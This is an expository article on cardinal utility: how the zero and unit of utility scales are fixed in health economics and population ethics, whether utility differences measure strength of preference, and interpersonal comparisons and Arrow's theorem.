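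Multiplying the original utilities by 1,000 gives 0, 3,000 and 8,000, but the person would make the same choices, so the larger numbers don't mean they care more about ice cream. *Pinpointing Utility* argues that even the choice in hell has the same structure as choosing lunch from a BLT, a turkey club and a handful of dirt. High stakes matter when decisions draw on the same limited resource, such as time to think. Suppose that, on one person's scale, two flavours of ice cream differ by 5 and two job offers differ by 5,000. Raising the chance of picking the better job by one percentage point is worth 50, ten times the difference between the flavours, so the person should spend the evening thinking about the jobs. This reasoning is sound because both differences are on the same scale.

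Claims to have reached "90% of the best possible utility" also depend on the zero. If chocolate is the best outcome available, at 8, an option with an expected utility of 7.2 reaches 90%. Adding 4 to every utility raises that option to 93%, and adding 1,000 raises even vanilla to 99.5%. Naming the bottom of the range as well as the top fixes this. The option is 90% of the way from nothing to chocolate, so it is as good as a 90% chance of chocolate and a 10% chance of nothing. It is also 84% of the way from vanilla to chocolate.

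### Death as the zero in health economics

Many useful zeros are shorthand for a reference outcome. If everyone knows that we are measuring utility from "nothing", we can set the utility of "nothing" to 0 and stop mentioning it. Bargaining theorists often measure from the outcome if there is no agreement in the same way. A zero is more than a convention only if some further fact determines where it lies.

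Health economists compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They give each year of life a weight, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0, so ten years at 0.5 count as five QALYs. One way to find the weight, the time trade-off, is to ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer is five, the weight is 0.5. It abbreviates a ratio of differences:

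(u(state) − u(dead)) / (u(full health) − u(dead)).

*Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* writes a weight in this form, subtracting the estimated value of death in both the numerator and the denominator.

Time gives this zero more substance than the zero in the ice-cream example. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, consider a person who spends T years in a health state Q and then dies. They assume that the person is neutral about risks to the length of life, so that only the expected number of years matters. Utility then rises or falls by the same amount with every year in Q:

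U(Q, T) = c(Q) + V(Q)T.

If T is 0, the person spends no time in any state, so every state amounts to the same outcome, immediate death. This zero-condition makes c the same for every state, so we can set it to 0, which leaves U(Q, T) = V(Q)T.

The zero of V is not a convention, although setting c to 0 still is. V(Q) is the change in utility from one more year in Q, so adding a constant to U doesn't affect it. V is positive if the person wants more time in Q, 0 if they don't mind how long it lasts, and negative if Q is bad enough that they want less.

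Miyamoto and colleagues think nobody could violate the zero-condition, but they concede that neutrality about risk is unrealistic, because people discount later years and dislike gambling with their lives. They show that a weaker condition still justifies the zero. Under this condition, value need not be proportional to time, but attitudes to gambles over time must be the same in every state that is not exactly as good as death. Some preferences violate even this condition. For example, a person might want to live in a severe state for a short time but no longer, in which case no single weight describes the state.

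Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, argue that health economists don't need to place death on the scale. Comparing treatments requires only gains in QALYs, which an interval scale can measure. The health economist George Torrance and colleagues put death at 0 in 1972, and said they did so "arbitrarily" and for convenience.

Bram Roudijk, Rogier Donders and Peep Stalmeier defend the usual practice of assigning zero to being dead. According to a summary by Radboudumc (2018), a Dutch university medical centre, their main reason is that a model that multiplies quality by time needs a state whose duration makes no difference, and only being dead qualifies. They also tried to show by example that an interval scale fails. Alice is indifferent between 10 years in full health followed by 10 at a weight of 0.7, and 15 years in full health followed by 5 at 0.4, because each gives 17 QALYs.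 Adding 2 to the value of each length of time changes the totals to 20.4 and 19.8, so Alice would no longer be indifferent. Schneider (2020), in *Setting Dead at Zero?*, found the ice-cream mistake in this calculation. Each option also includes zero years in the health state that appears only in the other option, and that 0 must become 2 as well, which makes both totals 21.2.

Schneider's correction defeats that example, but it also shows why we can't leave death out. Suppose treatment A raises a patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years, while treatment B gives a patient three more years at 0.5. If researchers move the zero from death to a state whose weight was −1, and keep full health at 1, the weights 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.75 and 0.85, and death's weight should be 0.5.

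| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale, death at 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New scale, death moved to 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| New scale, death left at 0 | 1 | 2.25 |

In the first two rows, A's gain is 4/3 of B's. The last row reverses the order because it rescales every state except death. An older edition of a standard textbook objected that a non-zero value for death would produce infinite streams of numbers, since people stay dead forever. Schneider replies that these streams cancel when we compare treatments. In the second row, everything after death cancels except the three years by which B postpones it.

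Sampson and colleagues want to drop death as an anchor while still assigning zero QALYs to the dead, the combination in the last row. This is harmless when treatments affect only quality of life, but when some treatments extend life, the choice of anchor determines how much the extra years count. Still, they have strong evidence that people struggle to value death. In one study they cite, more than 40% of respondents did not realise that a ten-year time trade-off implied a shorter life expectancy. Attitudes to euthanasia also affect the answers, so a weight may reflect more than health.

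States worse than death cause further problems. An influential British study used a method that could produce values as low as −39, and the researchers then compressed the negative values so that the lowest possible one was −1. This shrank the largest possible gap between death and a worse state from 39 times the gap between death and full health to the same size. No positive affine transformation can do this while keeping death at 0 and full health at 1. *Measurement, modeling and QALYs* doubts that weights of zero or below make sense at all.

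Other scales avoid the issue by putting 0 somewhere other than death. The ICECAP questionnaires, which measure what people are able to do and be, put it at "no capabilities". *Happy with Your Capabilities?* notes that this leaves the position of death unclear, so these scores can't by themselves show how many extra years of life an improvement in health is worth.

Even if death is a sound zero for each person, the gap between death and full health might not be a sound unit for comparing people. In *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, Jakubczyk (2022) describes two friends who rate the worst state on a health questionnaire, with death at 0 and full health at 1. Rachel values it at −1 and Ross at 0.5, so the average is −0.25, which is below death. Yet their views are symmetrical. For Rachel, falling from full health to the worst state is twice as bad as dying, and for Ross, dying is twice as bad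 as falling to the worst state. If each person's greatest loss counts as 1 instead, the average loss is 0.75 for both outcomes. Jakubczyk applied this method to a Polish survey of 1,252 people, 63% of whom valued the worst state below death, and the state's average value rose from about −0.41 to −0.25.

Such choices affect which medicines patients receive. NICE, Britain's medicines assessor, has adopted a new method of valuing quality of life. Writing for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warns in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it.

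### The level at which a life is worth starting

Population ethics compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Theories that add up well-being need a zero for this, even if we assume that a single scale covers everyone. Suppose two people each have a well-being of 5 and a third person would have 2. Creating the third person raises the total from 10 to 12. But if we first subtract 3 from every level, creating that person lowers the total from 4 to 3. The subtraction changes the ranking because it applies to three people in one outcome and only two in the other. If the same people existed in both outcomes, it would lower both totals equally.

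A total view therefore needs a neutral level, at which creating a life is neither better nor worse than not creating it. Preferences between gambles over existing people's outcomes don't determine this level, because someone could rank every possible course of their own life, and every gamble over those courses, without implying anything about whether to create another person.

Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, lists five proposals for the zero point. Partha Dasgupta chose a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome chose a life that never gets better or worse over time. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson chose the value that lives approach as they become arbitrarily short. Matthew Adler chose the value of never existing, and later, with Nicolas Treich, the worst possible life in the outcomes under consideration.

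These levels can differ. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a life can be better for someone than never existing even though adding it makes the world worse. Other philosophers deny that it makes sense to compare a life with non-existence. If some possible lives are worse than never existing, the worst possible life is below the level of never existing.

Nebel also argues that choosing a level to call zero isn't enough: "Merely calling some temperature zero doesn't make it zero temperature." Unless a life at that level contains no well-being, the total is only a sum of differences from the level. This objection matters less to someone who only wants to rank populations, because they can use a sum of differences from Dasgupta's level. But Dasgupta's zero comes from an ethical judgement about creating people, and someone with a different view can reject it.

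Doing without a zero also causes a problem. If the ranking can use only the information in an interval scale, then, given modest further assumptions, adding people is good exactly when their lives are better than the existing average. So in a world where every life is horrible, it would be good to add lives that are only slightly less horrible, which Nebel finds unacceptable.

### Building a zero by joining things together

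Length has a real zero because we can lay rods end to end. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* sets out the general method, called extensive measurement. It needs a set of objects, a way to rank them and a way to join any two into a third. The ranking must be complete and transitive. When we join three objects, it must not matter which two we join first, and joining the same object to two others must not change how those two rank. Finally, no object can be infinitely greater than another. If rod a is even slightly longer than rod b, and we lay equal numbers of copies of each in two rows, the row of a's will eventually make up for any extra length the row of b's started with.

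When these conditions hold, we can give each object a number U such that longer rods get higher numbers and

U(a joined to b) = U(a) + U(b).

We can multiply every number by the same positive constant, but we can't add a constant to every number, because adding 5, for example, would raise the left side of the equation by 5 and the right side by 10. The numbers therefore form a ratio scale. An object that makes no difference when joined to any other must get 0, so the facts about joining determine the zero.

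To apply this to well-being, we need things that can be joined. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested joining episodes of pleasure and pain one after the other. An episode gets 0 if adding it makes an experience neither better nor worse. The drawback is that order can't matter. An hour at 2 and an hour at −1 add up to 1 whichever comes first, but many people would rather have the bad hour first. The ban on infinite differences also implies that for any wonderful life, however long, a long enough series of barely pleasant moments is better.

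Nebel examines other ways to join things, and each has its own problems. Joining whole populations and ranking them by how good they are assumes that a population's goodness is the sum of the goodness of its lives. Egalitarians reject this, because adding the same group to two populations can create inequality in one and not in the other. Another method imagines one person living many lives in sequence, but it implies that repeating the same good life would always be an improvement. A more flexible method joins basic facts that are good or bad for someone, such as being happy now, but it requires substitutes that are equally good and don't interact. Such substitutes may not exist if the greatest goods depend on how the parts of a life fit together.

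The way of joining must also be natural. Otherwise, anyone could take an arbitrary scale with coffee at 10 and tea at 6, and declare that joining them produces whatever has a utility of 16. That would only copy the scale's arbitrary zero into the definition of joining. Nebel considers it an open question whether well-being meets the conditions. The philosopher Simon Knutsson is more sceptical, and doesn't believe that happiness or suffering has enough structure for anyone to sum it.

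Even a successful additive scale might not match vNM utility. Suppose a null experience scores 0 on the additive scale and two holidays score 4 and 1, but the person ranks gambles by the expected square root of these scores. The better holiday then contains four times as much well-being as the other, but its gain in vNM utility over the null experience is only twice as large.

### Luce's three types of people

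Duncan Luce (2011), in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, argues that joining things can sometimes fix the unit as well as the zero. He considers a person who receives two sums of money together. Theories of gambling multiply utilities as well as adding them, so Luce allows a rule with a product in it:

U(x and y) = U(x) + U(y) + δU(x)U(y),

where δ is 1, 0 or −1. Receiving no money has a utility of 0 because it adds nothing to any other sum. This zero assumes that people value changes from where they stand now. If they value their total wealth instead, receiving nothing has no special place on the scale.

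If δ is 0, the rule is ordinary addition and the unit remains free. If δ is 1 and a sum of money has a utility of 1, two such sums together have a utility of 1 + 1 + 1, or 3. Doubling every utility would give 2 and 6, but the rule would then require 2 + 2 + 4, or 8. Luce therefore calls the scale absolute when δ is 1 or −1. He proposes a test that compares a more variable gamble with a less variable one. He calls people with δ = 1 risk-seeking because they prefer the more variable gamble, and people with δ = −1 risk-averse because they prefer the less variable one. People with δ = 0 are risk-neutral.

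Luce concludes that we can compare utilities between people who are risk-seeking or risk-averse, but if one person is risk-seeking and the other is risk-averse, we can compare only utilities between −1 and 1. He rules out comparisons that involve risk-neutral people. He concedes that nobody has yet shown that people fall into these three types.

The unit is fixed only because δ must be 1 or −1. If δ can be ½, the doubled scale also works, because 2 + 2 + ½ × 4 is 6. Luce's rule gives a convenient unit for each person who isn't risk-neutral, but it doesn't show that one person's unit is worth as much as another's.

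## Do utility differences measure how strongly someone prefers?

In the drinks example, the step from coffee to hot chocolate is twice the step from tea to coffee on every von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern leaned towards concluding from such ratios that the person prefers hot chocolate to coffee twice as strongly as they prefer coffee to tea. They thought it "plausible" that an indifference probability compares someone's preference for a first thing over a second with their preference for the second over a third (Karni and Weymark 2024, *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*). Other economists soon objected that choices between gambles can't show how the strengths of two preferences compare.

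### What choices between gambles leave open

Classical economists used "utility" for the satisfaction a person gets from something. When von Neumann and Morgenstern gave their numbers the same name, many readers thought they had revived the old idea. Daniel Ellsberg addressed this confusion in his first article, published in 1954. According to *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015), the article explained that the two kinds of utility have different origins and meanings. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) credits Ellsberg with being the first to clarify the distinctive meaning of the new numbers.

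Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made a related argument in 1957, which Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call straightforward but powerful. As with the drinks, a person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y exactly when u(w) − u(x) is greater than u(y) − u(z). This inequality comes from rearranging the gambles' expected utilities, and the vNM axioms concern which gambles a person prefers. So the inequality means only that the person prefers the first gamble to the second, not that they prefer w to x more than they prefer y to z.

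To see what could go wrong, imagine someone to whom every extra pound matters exactly as much as the one before, so that the felt value of a sum of money, meaning how much it matters to them, is the number of pounds. They are cautious, and their vNM utility is the square root of that number.

| Amount | Felt value | vNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £25 | 25 | 5 |
| £36 | 36 | 6 |
| £100 | 100 | 10 |

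Suppose that, for someone who receives £x, vNM utility is √x and felt value is x. An even chance of £0 or £100 then has an expected utility of 5, so it is as good as £25 for certain. The step from £0 to £25 equals the step from £25 to £100 in vNM utility, but the second step is three times the first in felt value. The two scales can also rank steps in opposite orders. The step from £0 to £25 is bigger than the step from £36 to £100 in vNM utility, by 5 to 4, but smaller in felt value, by 25 to 64. Both are interval scales, so ratios of differences are meaningful on each, but the vNM ratios describe preferences between gambles, while the felt-value ratios describe how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another.

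A second person might make all the same choices for another reason. Extra money matters less and less to them, so that felt value is itself the square root of the amount, and they are neutral about risks to felt value. No choice between gambles on money can distinguish these two people. If v is felt value and vNM utility is an increasing function f of v, the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion splits into two parts:

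−u''/u' = −v''/v' − v'f''(v)/f'(v).

The first part reflects how quickly the felt value of extra money falls, and the second reflects caution about felt value itself. At £100 the total is 0.005 per pound for both people. It comes entirely from the second part for the cautious person, and entirely from the first for the other person. Someone whose felt value is the amount raised to the power ¾, and whose vNM utility is felt value raised to the power ⅔, would get 0.0025 from each part. Someone's choices between gambles reveal only the total, not how much of it comes from each part.

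### Taking differences as the starting point

If gambles can't separate the two parts, perhaps we should ask about differences directly. Pareto noticed in 1909 that a consumer might know which of two changes would satisfy them more, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. The mathematician Franz Alt published axioms for them in 1936, but few people read his work. Suppes and Winet developed their own system in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955) without knowing about Alt's.

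They begin with a set of alternatives and two kinds of judgement. One is ordinary preference. The other compares gaps, as in "the gap between x and y is no greater than the gap between z and w". Neither involves probability. Eleven axioms govern the judgements:

- Preferences are complete and transitive, and so are comparisons of gaps (four axioms).
- The gap from x to y is the same size as the gap from y to x.
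- Any two alternatives have a midpoint, which is equally far from both.
- Replacing an alternative with one that the person likes equally well doesn't change how a gap compares with others.
- If y lies between x and z, the gap from x to y is smaller than the gap from x to z.
- Adjacent gaps add up. If each of two adjacent gaps is no greater than its counterpart in another pair, the first pair together span no more than the second.
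- If one gap is smaller than another, we can shorten the larger one slightly without making it smaller than the first.
- No gap is infinitely larger than another. A finite number of equal steps, each no bigger than the smaller gap, will cross the larger one.

To build the scale, we choose two alternatives and give the gap between them the value 1. The midpoint axiom lets us cut this gap into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and we measure other gaps by counting how many of these pieces fit into them. The last axiom ensures that the count is finite. Suppes and Winet prove that the resulting numbers are unique up to positive affine transformation, so this is an interval scale too.

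The two methods find the midpoint between £0 and £100 by asking different questions. If we ask the cautious person which amount makes the step up from £0 matter as much as the remaining step to £100, they answer £50. If we ask which amount is as good as a coin toss between £0 and £100, they answer £25. They can give both answers without violating any axiom on either list, because neither list has an axiom that connects gaps with gambles.

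We could add one. Suppose that whenever an outcome is the felt midpoint of two others, the person is indifferent between it and an even gamble on them. If the felt values of the two outcomes are a and b, this requires

f((a + b)/2) = ½f(a) + ½f(b).

When felt value can take any number in a range, the only increasing functions that satisfy this for every a and b are straight lines. The vNM scale and the felt scale would then differ only in their zero and unit.

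Suppes and Winet thought a link of this kind "intuitively reasonable". The argument for it is that a person should be indifferent to an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of felt value, since nothing favours either side. A cautious person can reply that they care more about avoiding the loss than about getting the gain. The vNM axioms don't settle this dispute about how to treat risk.

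### Can choices reveal the strength of a preference?

Many economists thought that only introspection could support comparisons of utility differences. Suppes and Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed" of introspection in fields such as welfare economics, but they also proposed tests that use choices. In one test, Jones owns two goods and can pay to upgrade either. If he would pay more for the first upgrade, it makes the bigger difference in utility. The test assumes that a bigger difference is worth a bigger payment, but not that utility is proportional to money.

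Their other test uses six household appliances of similar price. An experimenter gives a woman a toaster and a waxer, and offers to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she swaps the toaster, that swap presumably raises her utility more than the other would. But she is also choosing between two pairs, waffle iron with waxer and toaster with blender, so the test works only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on which others she has. Six appliances are too few to satisfy the midpoint axiom, though a larger set would come closer.

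Baccelli and Mongin examine three kinds of choice that Suppes hoped would reveal differences in preference. The first is choice between gambles. Suppes and two colleagues found that their subjects preferred betting on heads to betting on tails, so to make the gamble fair they used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its sides. But a fair die doesn't answer Luce and Raiffa's objection, because the choices still reflect attitudes to risk.

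The second kind uses how often people choose one thing over another, on the assumption that a stronger preference produces more consistent choices. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a counterexample. A boy can barely decide between a pony and either of two bicycles. He slightly favours the pony over the ordinary bicycle and the fancy bicycle over the pony, yet he picks the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one every time. If the frequencies measured differences in utility, two tiny differences would have to add up to a large one.

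Only the third kind, choices between swaps without any risk, passes Baccelli and Mongin's tests. However, they reject one of the 1955 axioms, which treats the gap from x to y as equal to the gap from y to x. Applied to preferences, it would make a person indifferent between moving up and moving down. Suppes's later systems instead require that if one swap is better than another, undoing the first is worse than undoing the second. One remaining practical problem is that an experimenter may have to force people to choose between two swaps that both make them worse off, although Suppes's rule lets us infer their choice from their preference between the reverse swaps.

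Even this scale depends on the convention of representing gaps by subtraction. If we replace each utility with its exponential and compare ratios instead of differences, every judgement about swaps stays the same, much as it did when we used powers of 2 for the drinks. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the scale is unique only given this convention, but they don't think this stops it from representing the strength of preferences.

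Some utility differences can be compared without gambles or swaps. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, observes that if someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the gap between coffee and water is at least as big as the gap between coffee and tea on every scale that keeps the order. More generally, a gap is at least as big as any gap that lies inside it. A step up is also always bigger than a step down. In the money example, the step from £0 to £100 is bigger than the step from £25 to £36 on any increasing scale.

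A simple ranking doesn't settle comparisons between gaps that are separate or only partly overlap. Baccelli calculates that when four alternatives a, b, c and d are ranked without ties, the steps from b to a and from d to c are incomparable in 8 of the 24 possible orders. But 12 of the other 16 are easy cases that compare a step up with a step down. When both steps go up, the ranking doesn't settle four of the six orders. These include the cases where felt value and vNM utility can disagree, such as £0 to £25 against £36 to £100.

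### Is a sum of vNM utilities a sum of welfare?

The distinction matters most when economists add up utilities to judge what is best for a group. John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that, under certain conditions, a social ranking must follow a sum of people's vNM utilities. He took this as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities might not measure welfare. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it concerned utilitarianism proper. The criticism became better known after John Weymark surveyed the debate and formalized Sen's objection in 1991.

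Squaring each gamble's expected utility, as with the drinks, leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. For the cautious person, the coin toss between £0 and £100 then gets 25 instead of 5, and 25 is also the felt value of the £25 that they consider just as good. If the squared scale measures welfare, Harsanyi's formula adds up the square roots of people's welfare.

Suppose two people are both like this, and assume for the moment that we can compare the felt value each gets from a given sum of money. One policy gives each of them £49. Another gives £144 to one and nothing to the other.

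| | Sum of vNM utilities | Sum of felt values |
|---|---|---|
| £49 each | 14 | 98 |
| £144 and £0 | 12 | 144 |

The sum of vNM utilities is higher under the equal policy, but total felt value is higher under the unequal one. Adding up square roots of welfare gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Philosophers call such a view prioritarian and usually treat it as a rival to utilitarianism.

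Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing an elaborate "camouflage operation". If we always choose the policy with the highest sum of vNM utilities, he saw nothing to gain from refusing to call those utilities welfare. Sen thought people could judge welfare by introspection and needn't derive it from choices. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse offered another defence. Weymark concedes that their argument correctly identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it succeeds as a normative argument.

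The most developed reply is Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, which argues that before decision theory, "well-being" had no meaning precise enough for Harsanyi to get wrong. Greaves imagines a team storing cubic packages, where someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" refers to side length, and no if it refers to area or volume. Ordinary usage settles which package is bigger, but not which is twice as big. Greaves thinks talk of well-being similarly left several scales open, and that Harsanyi made the word precise by choosing one, then argued for the resulting theory.

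Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale. If happiness comes in a finite number of distinguishable levels, we could count the levels between two states. If it depends on something physical, such as how fast certain neurons fire, we could use that quantity. But two states might have many levels between them without the difference mattering much. The vNM scale comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for someone's good, so it must have some connection with how much a change matters. Greaves treats this as a reason to prefer the vNM scale, though she calls her discussion of what the word meant "somewhat inconclusive".

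Only part of the dispute is about words. If Harsanyi's conditions hold and the two people count equally, giving each person £49 is the better of the two policies, whether we describe the formula as a sum of welfare or a sum of its square roots. Someone who prefers the unequal policy has to reject one of the conditions. Suppose a coin toss gives both people £144 or both nothing. Each would rather have £49 for certain, because its utility is 7 and the toss's expected utility is 6. But the toss has an expected total felt value of 144, against 98 for the certain payments, so anyone who maximizes that total must choose the toss against the wishes of both people. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question, and redefining "well-being" doesn't answer it.

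Greaves's reply is less convincing if there is a good independent measure of felt value. Mongin and Fleurbaey's attempts to repair Harsanyi's argument add a second measure of well-being, then axioms that make it agree with vNM utility. Greaves objects that the second measure is "uninterpreted mathematics" until someone explains what it refers to. The swaps that Suppes and Winet proposed might provide that explanation, at least for goods whose values don't depend on each other. If people's answers satisfied the difference axioms but disagreed with their choices between gambles, there would be two well-defined quantities, and anyone adding up welfare would need a reason to choose one. Karni and Weymark choose on ethical grounds, judging that differences in suitably rescaled vNM utility are the ones that should count.

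## Why can two people's utilities not simply be added?

The totals for "£49 each" and "£144 and nothing" rest on the assumption that both people's scales have the same unit. The vNM axioms don't establish a shared unit. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between two plans, x and y, for a garden they share. Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** |
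| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Bob, with every number multiplied by 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **New total** | **6** | **7** |

On the first set of numbers, x wins by 4 to 3. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 3 changes none of his preferences, but now y wins by 7 to 6. On the original numbers, moving from x to y lowers Ann's utility by 2 and raises Bob's by 1, so y wins whenever we multiply Bob's utilities by more than 2. Adding a constant to Bob's utilities doesn't change which option wins. If we add 10 to his original utilities, making them 11 and 12, the totals are 14 and 13, and x still wins by 1.

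Each vNM scale comes from one person's choices between gambles, so Ann's choices don't determine the scale for Bob. We can therefore replace each of Ann's utilities u with au + b and each of Bob's with cu + d, where a and c are any positive numbers. A statement about both people passes the invariance criterion only if no such pair of changes alters its truth value. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) applies this test to comparisons between people. "Ann is better off than Bob under x" fails because adding 10 to Bob's utilities can make it false. "Ann loses more than Bob gains if they move from x to y" also fails, because tripling Bob's utilities can make it false.

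### Comparing levels and comparing gains

One of those statements compares levels of utility, and the other compares a loss with a gain. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives an everyday example of the second kind, in which someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The ticket holder has to compare how much the concert would add for each friend, not how happy each friend is overall.

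Different ethical theories require different comparisons between people. Utilitarians add up utilities, so they need to compare one person's gains with another's losses. The philosopher John Rawls wanted to make the worst-off people as well off as possible. If we measure how well off people are by their utility, his rule requires comparing their utility levels. Moving the zero of Bob's scale adds the same amount to his utility in every outcome, so it can change who counts as worst off but not which outcome has the highest total.

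| Bob's utilities for x and y | Totals for x and y | Lowest utility under x and y | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 1 and 1 | Tie |
| 2 and 3 | 5 and 4 | 2 and 1 | x |
| 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 0 and 1 | y |

The total is always 1 higher for x, because moving Bob's zero adds the same amount to both options. Comparing totals therefore doesn't require a common zero, as long as the same people exist under every option. But moving Bob's zero can change who is worst off, and therefore which option ranks higher under the other rule.

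Replacing all four of Ann's and Bob's utilities in the last row with their square roots keeps every level in the same order, so the rule about the worst-off still favours y. But the totals become about 1.7 for x and 2 for y, so the sum now favours y as well. So knowing who is better off than whom isn't enough for adding utilities.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, sort the possibilities by which changes of scale leave the social ranking alone. Their later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002), matches each set of changes with the statements that are meaningful under it. The main cases are these:

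| Usual name | Permitted changes | Levels comparable between people? | Gains comparable between people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | Any increasing change, separately for each person | No | No |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | A separate zero and unit for each person | No | No |
| Cardinal, unit-comparable | Separate zeros, but one unit for everyone | No | Yes |
| Ordinal, level-comparable | Any increasing change, the same for everyone | Yes | No |
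| Cardinal, fully comparable | One zero and one unit for everyone | Yes | Yes |

"Cardinal" here means that ratios of utility differences are meaningful for each person, as they are for vNM utility. Without further information, vNM utilities belong in the second row. Adding utilities requires at least the information in the third row, and applying the rule about the worst-off requires at least the information in the fourth.

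With cardinal utilities, if we can compare two people's levels, we can usually compare their gains too. Suppose Ann under y is as well off as Bob under x, and Ann under x is as well off as Bob under y. Then Ann's gain from moving from y to x equals Bob's gain from moving from x to y. If Ann's utilities are 1 under y and 3 under x, Bob's utilities on her scale are 3 under y and 1 under x, so both options total 4. Harsanyi concludes that nobody who accepts cardinal utility can compare levels between people but refuse to compare gains. The argument requires two matches at different levels. If Ann's worst outcome were better than Bob's best, we could rank all their levels without knowing how their units compare.

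d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that giving everyone a common zero but separate units adds nothing if the position of that zero is arbitrary. Suppose Ann's utilities are 3 and 1 and Bob's are 1 and 2. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities, double Bob's, subtract 1 from everyone's and then halve Bob's, Ann is back at 3 and 1, but Bob is at 1.5 and 2.5. Each step either moved both zeros together or changed only Bob's unit, but the combined effect was to move Bob's zero alone. A rule unaffected by each of these steps must therefore also be unaffected by separate changes of zero.

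### What survives without comparisons

Some statements about two people pass the test even in the second row of the table. We can illustrate them by adding a third garden plan, z.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ann and Bob both prefer z to y, and no change of scale affects that. Unanimity can also cover gambles. Ann is indifferent between z and an even chance of x or y, because both have an expected utility of 2 for her. Bob prefers z, by 3 to 1.5. So z is better than the gamble for Bob and no worse for Ann. We could not have learned this from their rankings of the three plans alone.

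Ratios of a person's utility differences also stay the same when utilities are rescaled, and we can compare these ratios between people. Baccelli (2022) points out in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that this requires no assumption that utilities are comparable. If Ann puts plan z halfway between her worst plan and her best, and z is Bob's best plan, then z is higher in Bob's range than in Ann's, whichever scale we use for each of them. This doesn't show that z does more for Bob, because half of Ann's range might matter more than all of Bob's.

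The correlation between two people's utilities also stays the same under positive affine transformations of either person's utilities. To calculate it, we subtract each person's average utility from their utility for each plan, multiply Ann's difference for each plan by Bob's, and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the sum of Ann's squared differences times the sum of Bob's squared differences. Ann's differences are 1, −1 and 0, and Bob's are −1, 0 and 1, so the correlation is −1/√(2 × 2), or −0.5. Adding a constant to Bob's utilities changes his average by the same amount, so his differences stay the same. Tripling his utilities triples both the numerator and the denominator, so the correlation is still −0.5.

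The correlation measures how closely Ann and Bob agree, but it is the same whichever of them has more at stake. It also depends on which options are included. Without z, it would be −1, as it is whenever two people rank two options in opposite orders.

### Why cardinal utility doesn't escape Arrow's theorem

Unanimity doesn't rank x against y, or x against z, so society needs a way to settle conflicts. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive social ranking. The rule had to work for every combination of individual rankings, and to rank one option above another whenever everyone preferred it. The social ranking of two options also had to depend only on how people ranked those two. We'll call this last condition binary independence, to distinguish it from the vNM independence axiom. Arrow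 proved that the only rules meeting these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's rules used only the order of each person's preferences. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using vNM utilities instead does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can compare those utilities between people.

A ratio of utility differences involves at least three options, but binary independence requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. Bob's utilities for x and y are 1 and 2. If we multiply them by 100 and subtract 100, they become 0 and 100. Rescaling like this can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Suppose each person ranks x and y the same way in two cases, but with different utilities. We can rescale each person's utilities in the first case so that their numbers for x and y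 match those in the second. Rescaling can't change the social ranking, because utilities aren't comparable between people. By binary independence, society must then rank x and y the same way in both cases. The social ranking of each pair therefore depends only on how people order that pair, and Arrow's theorem applies.

The two-person case shows why only dictatorship is left. We strengthen unanimity slightly, so that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and two options are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. Together with binary independence, this makes the names of the options irrelevant, as d'Aspremont and Gevers show. Suppose Ann prefers x to both y and z, Bob prefers both y and z to x, and both people prefer z to y. Because names are irrelevant, the rule must treat the conflict over x and y like the conflict over x and z. If it calls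 both ties, y and z are each as good as x, so they must be equally good. But z must be better than y, because both people prefer it. So either Ann always wins such conflicts or Bob always does.

The two conflicts differ on Bob's scale because the step from x to z is twice the step from x to y. A rule could use this ratio only by considering all three plans together, which binary independence rules out.

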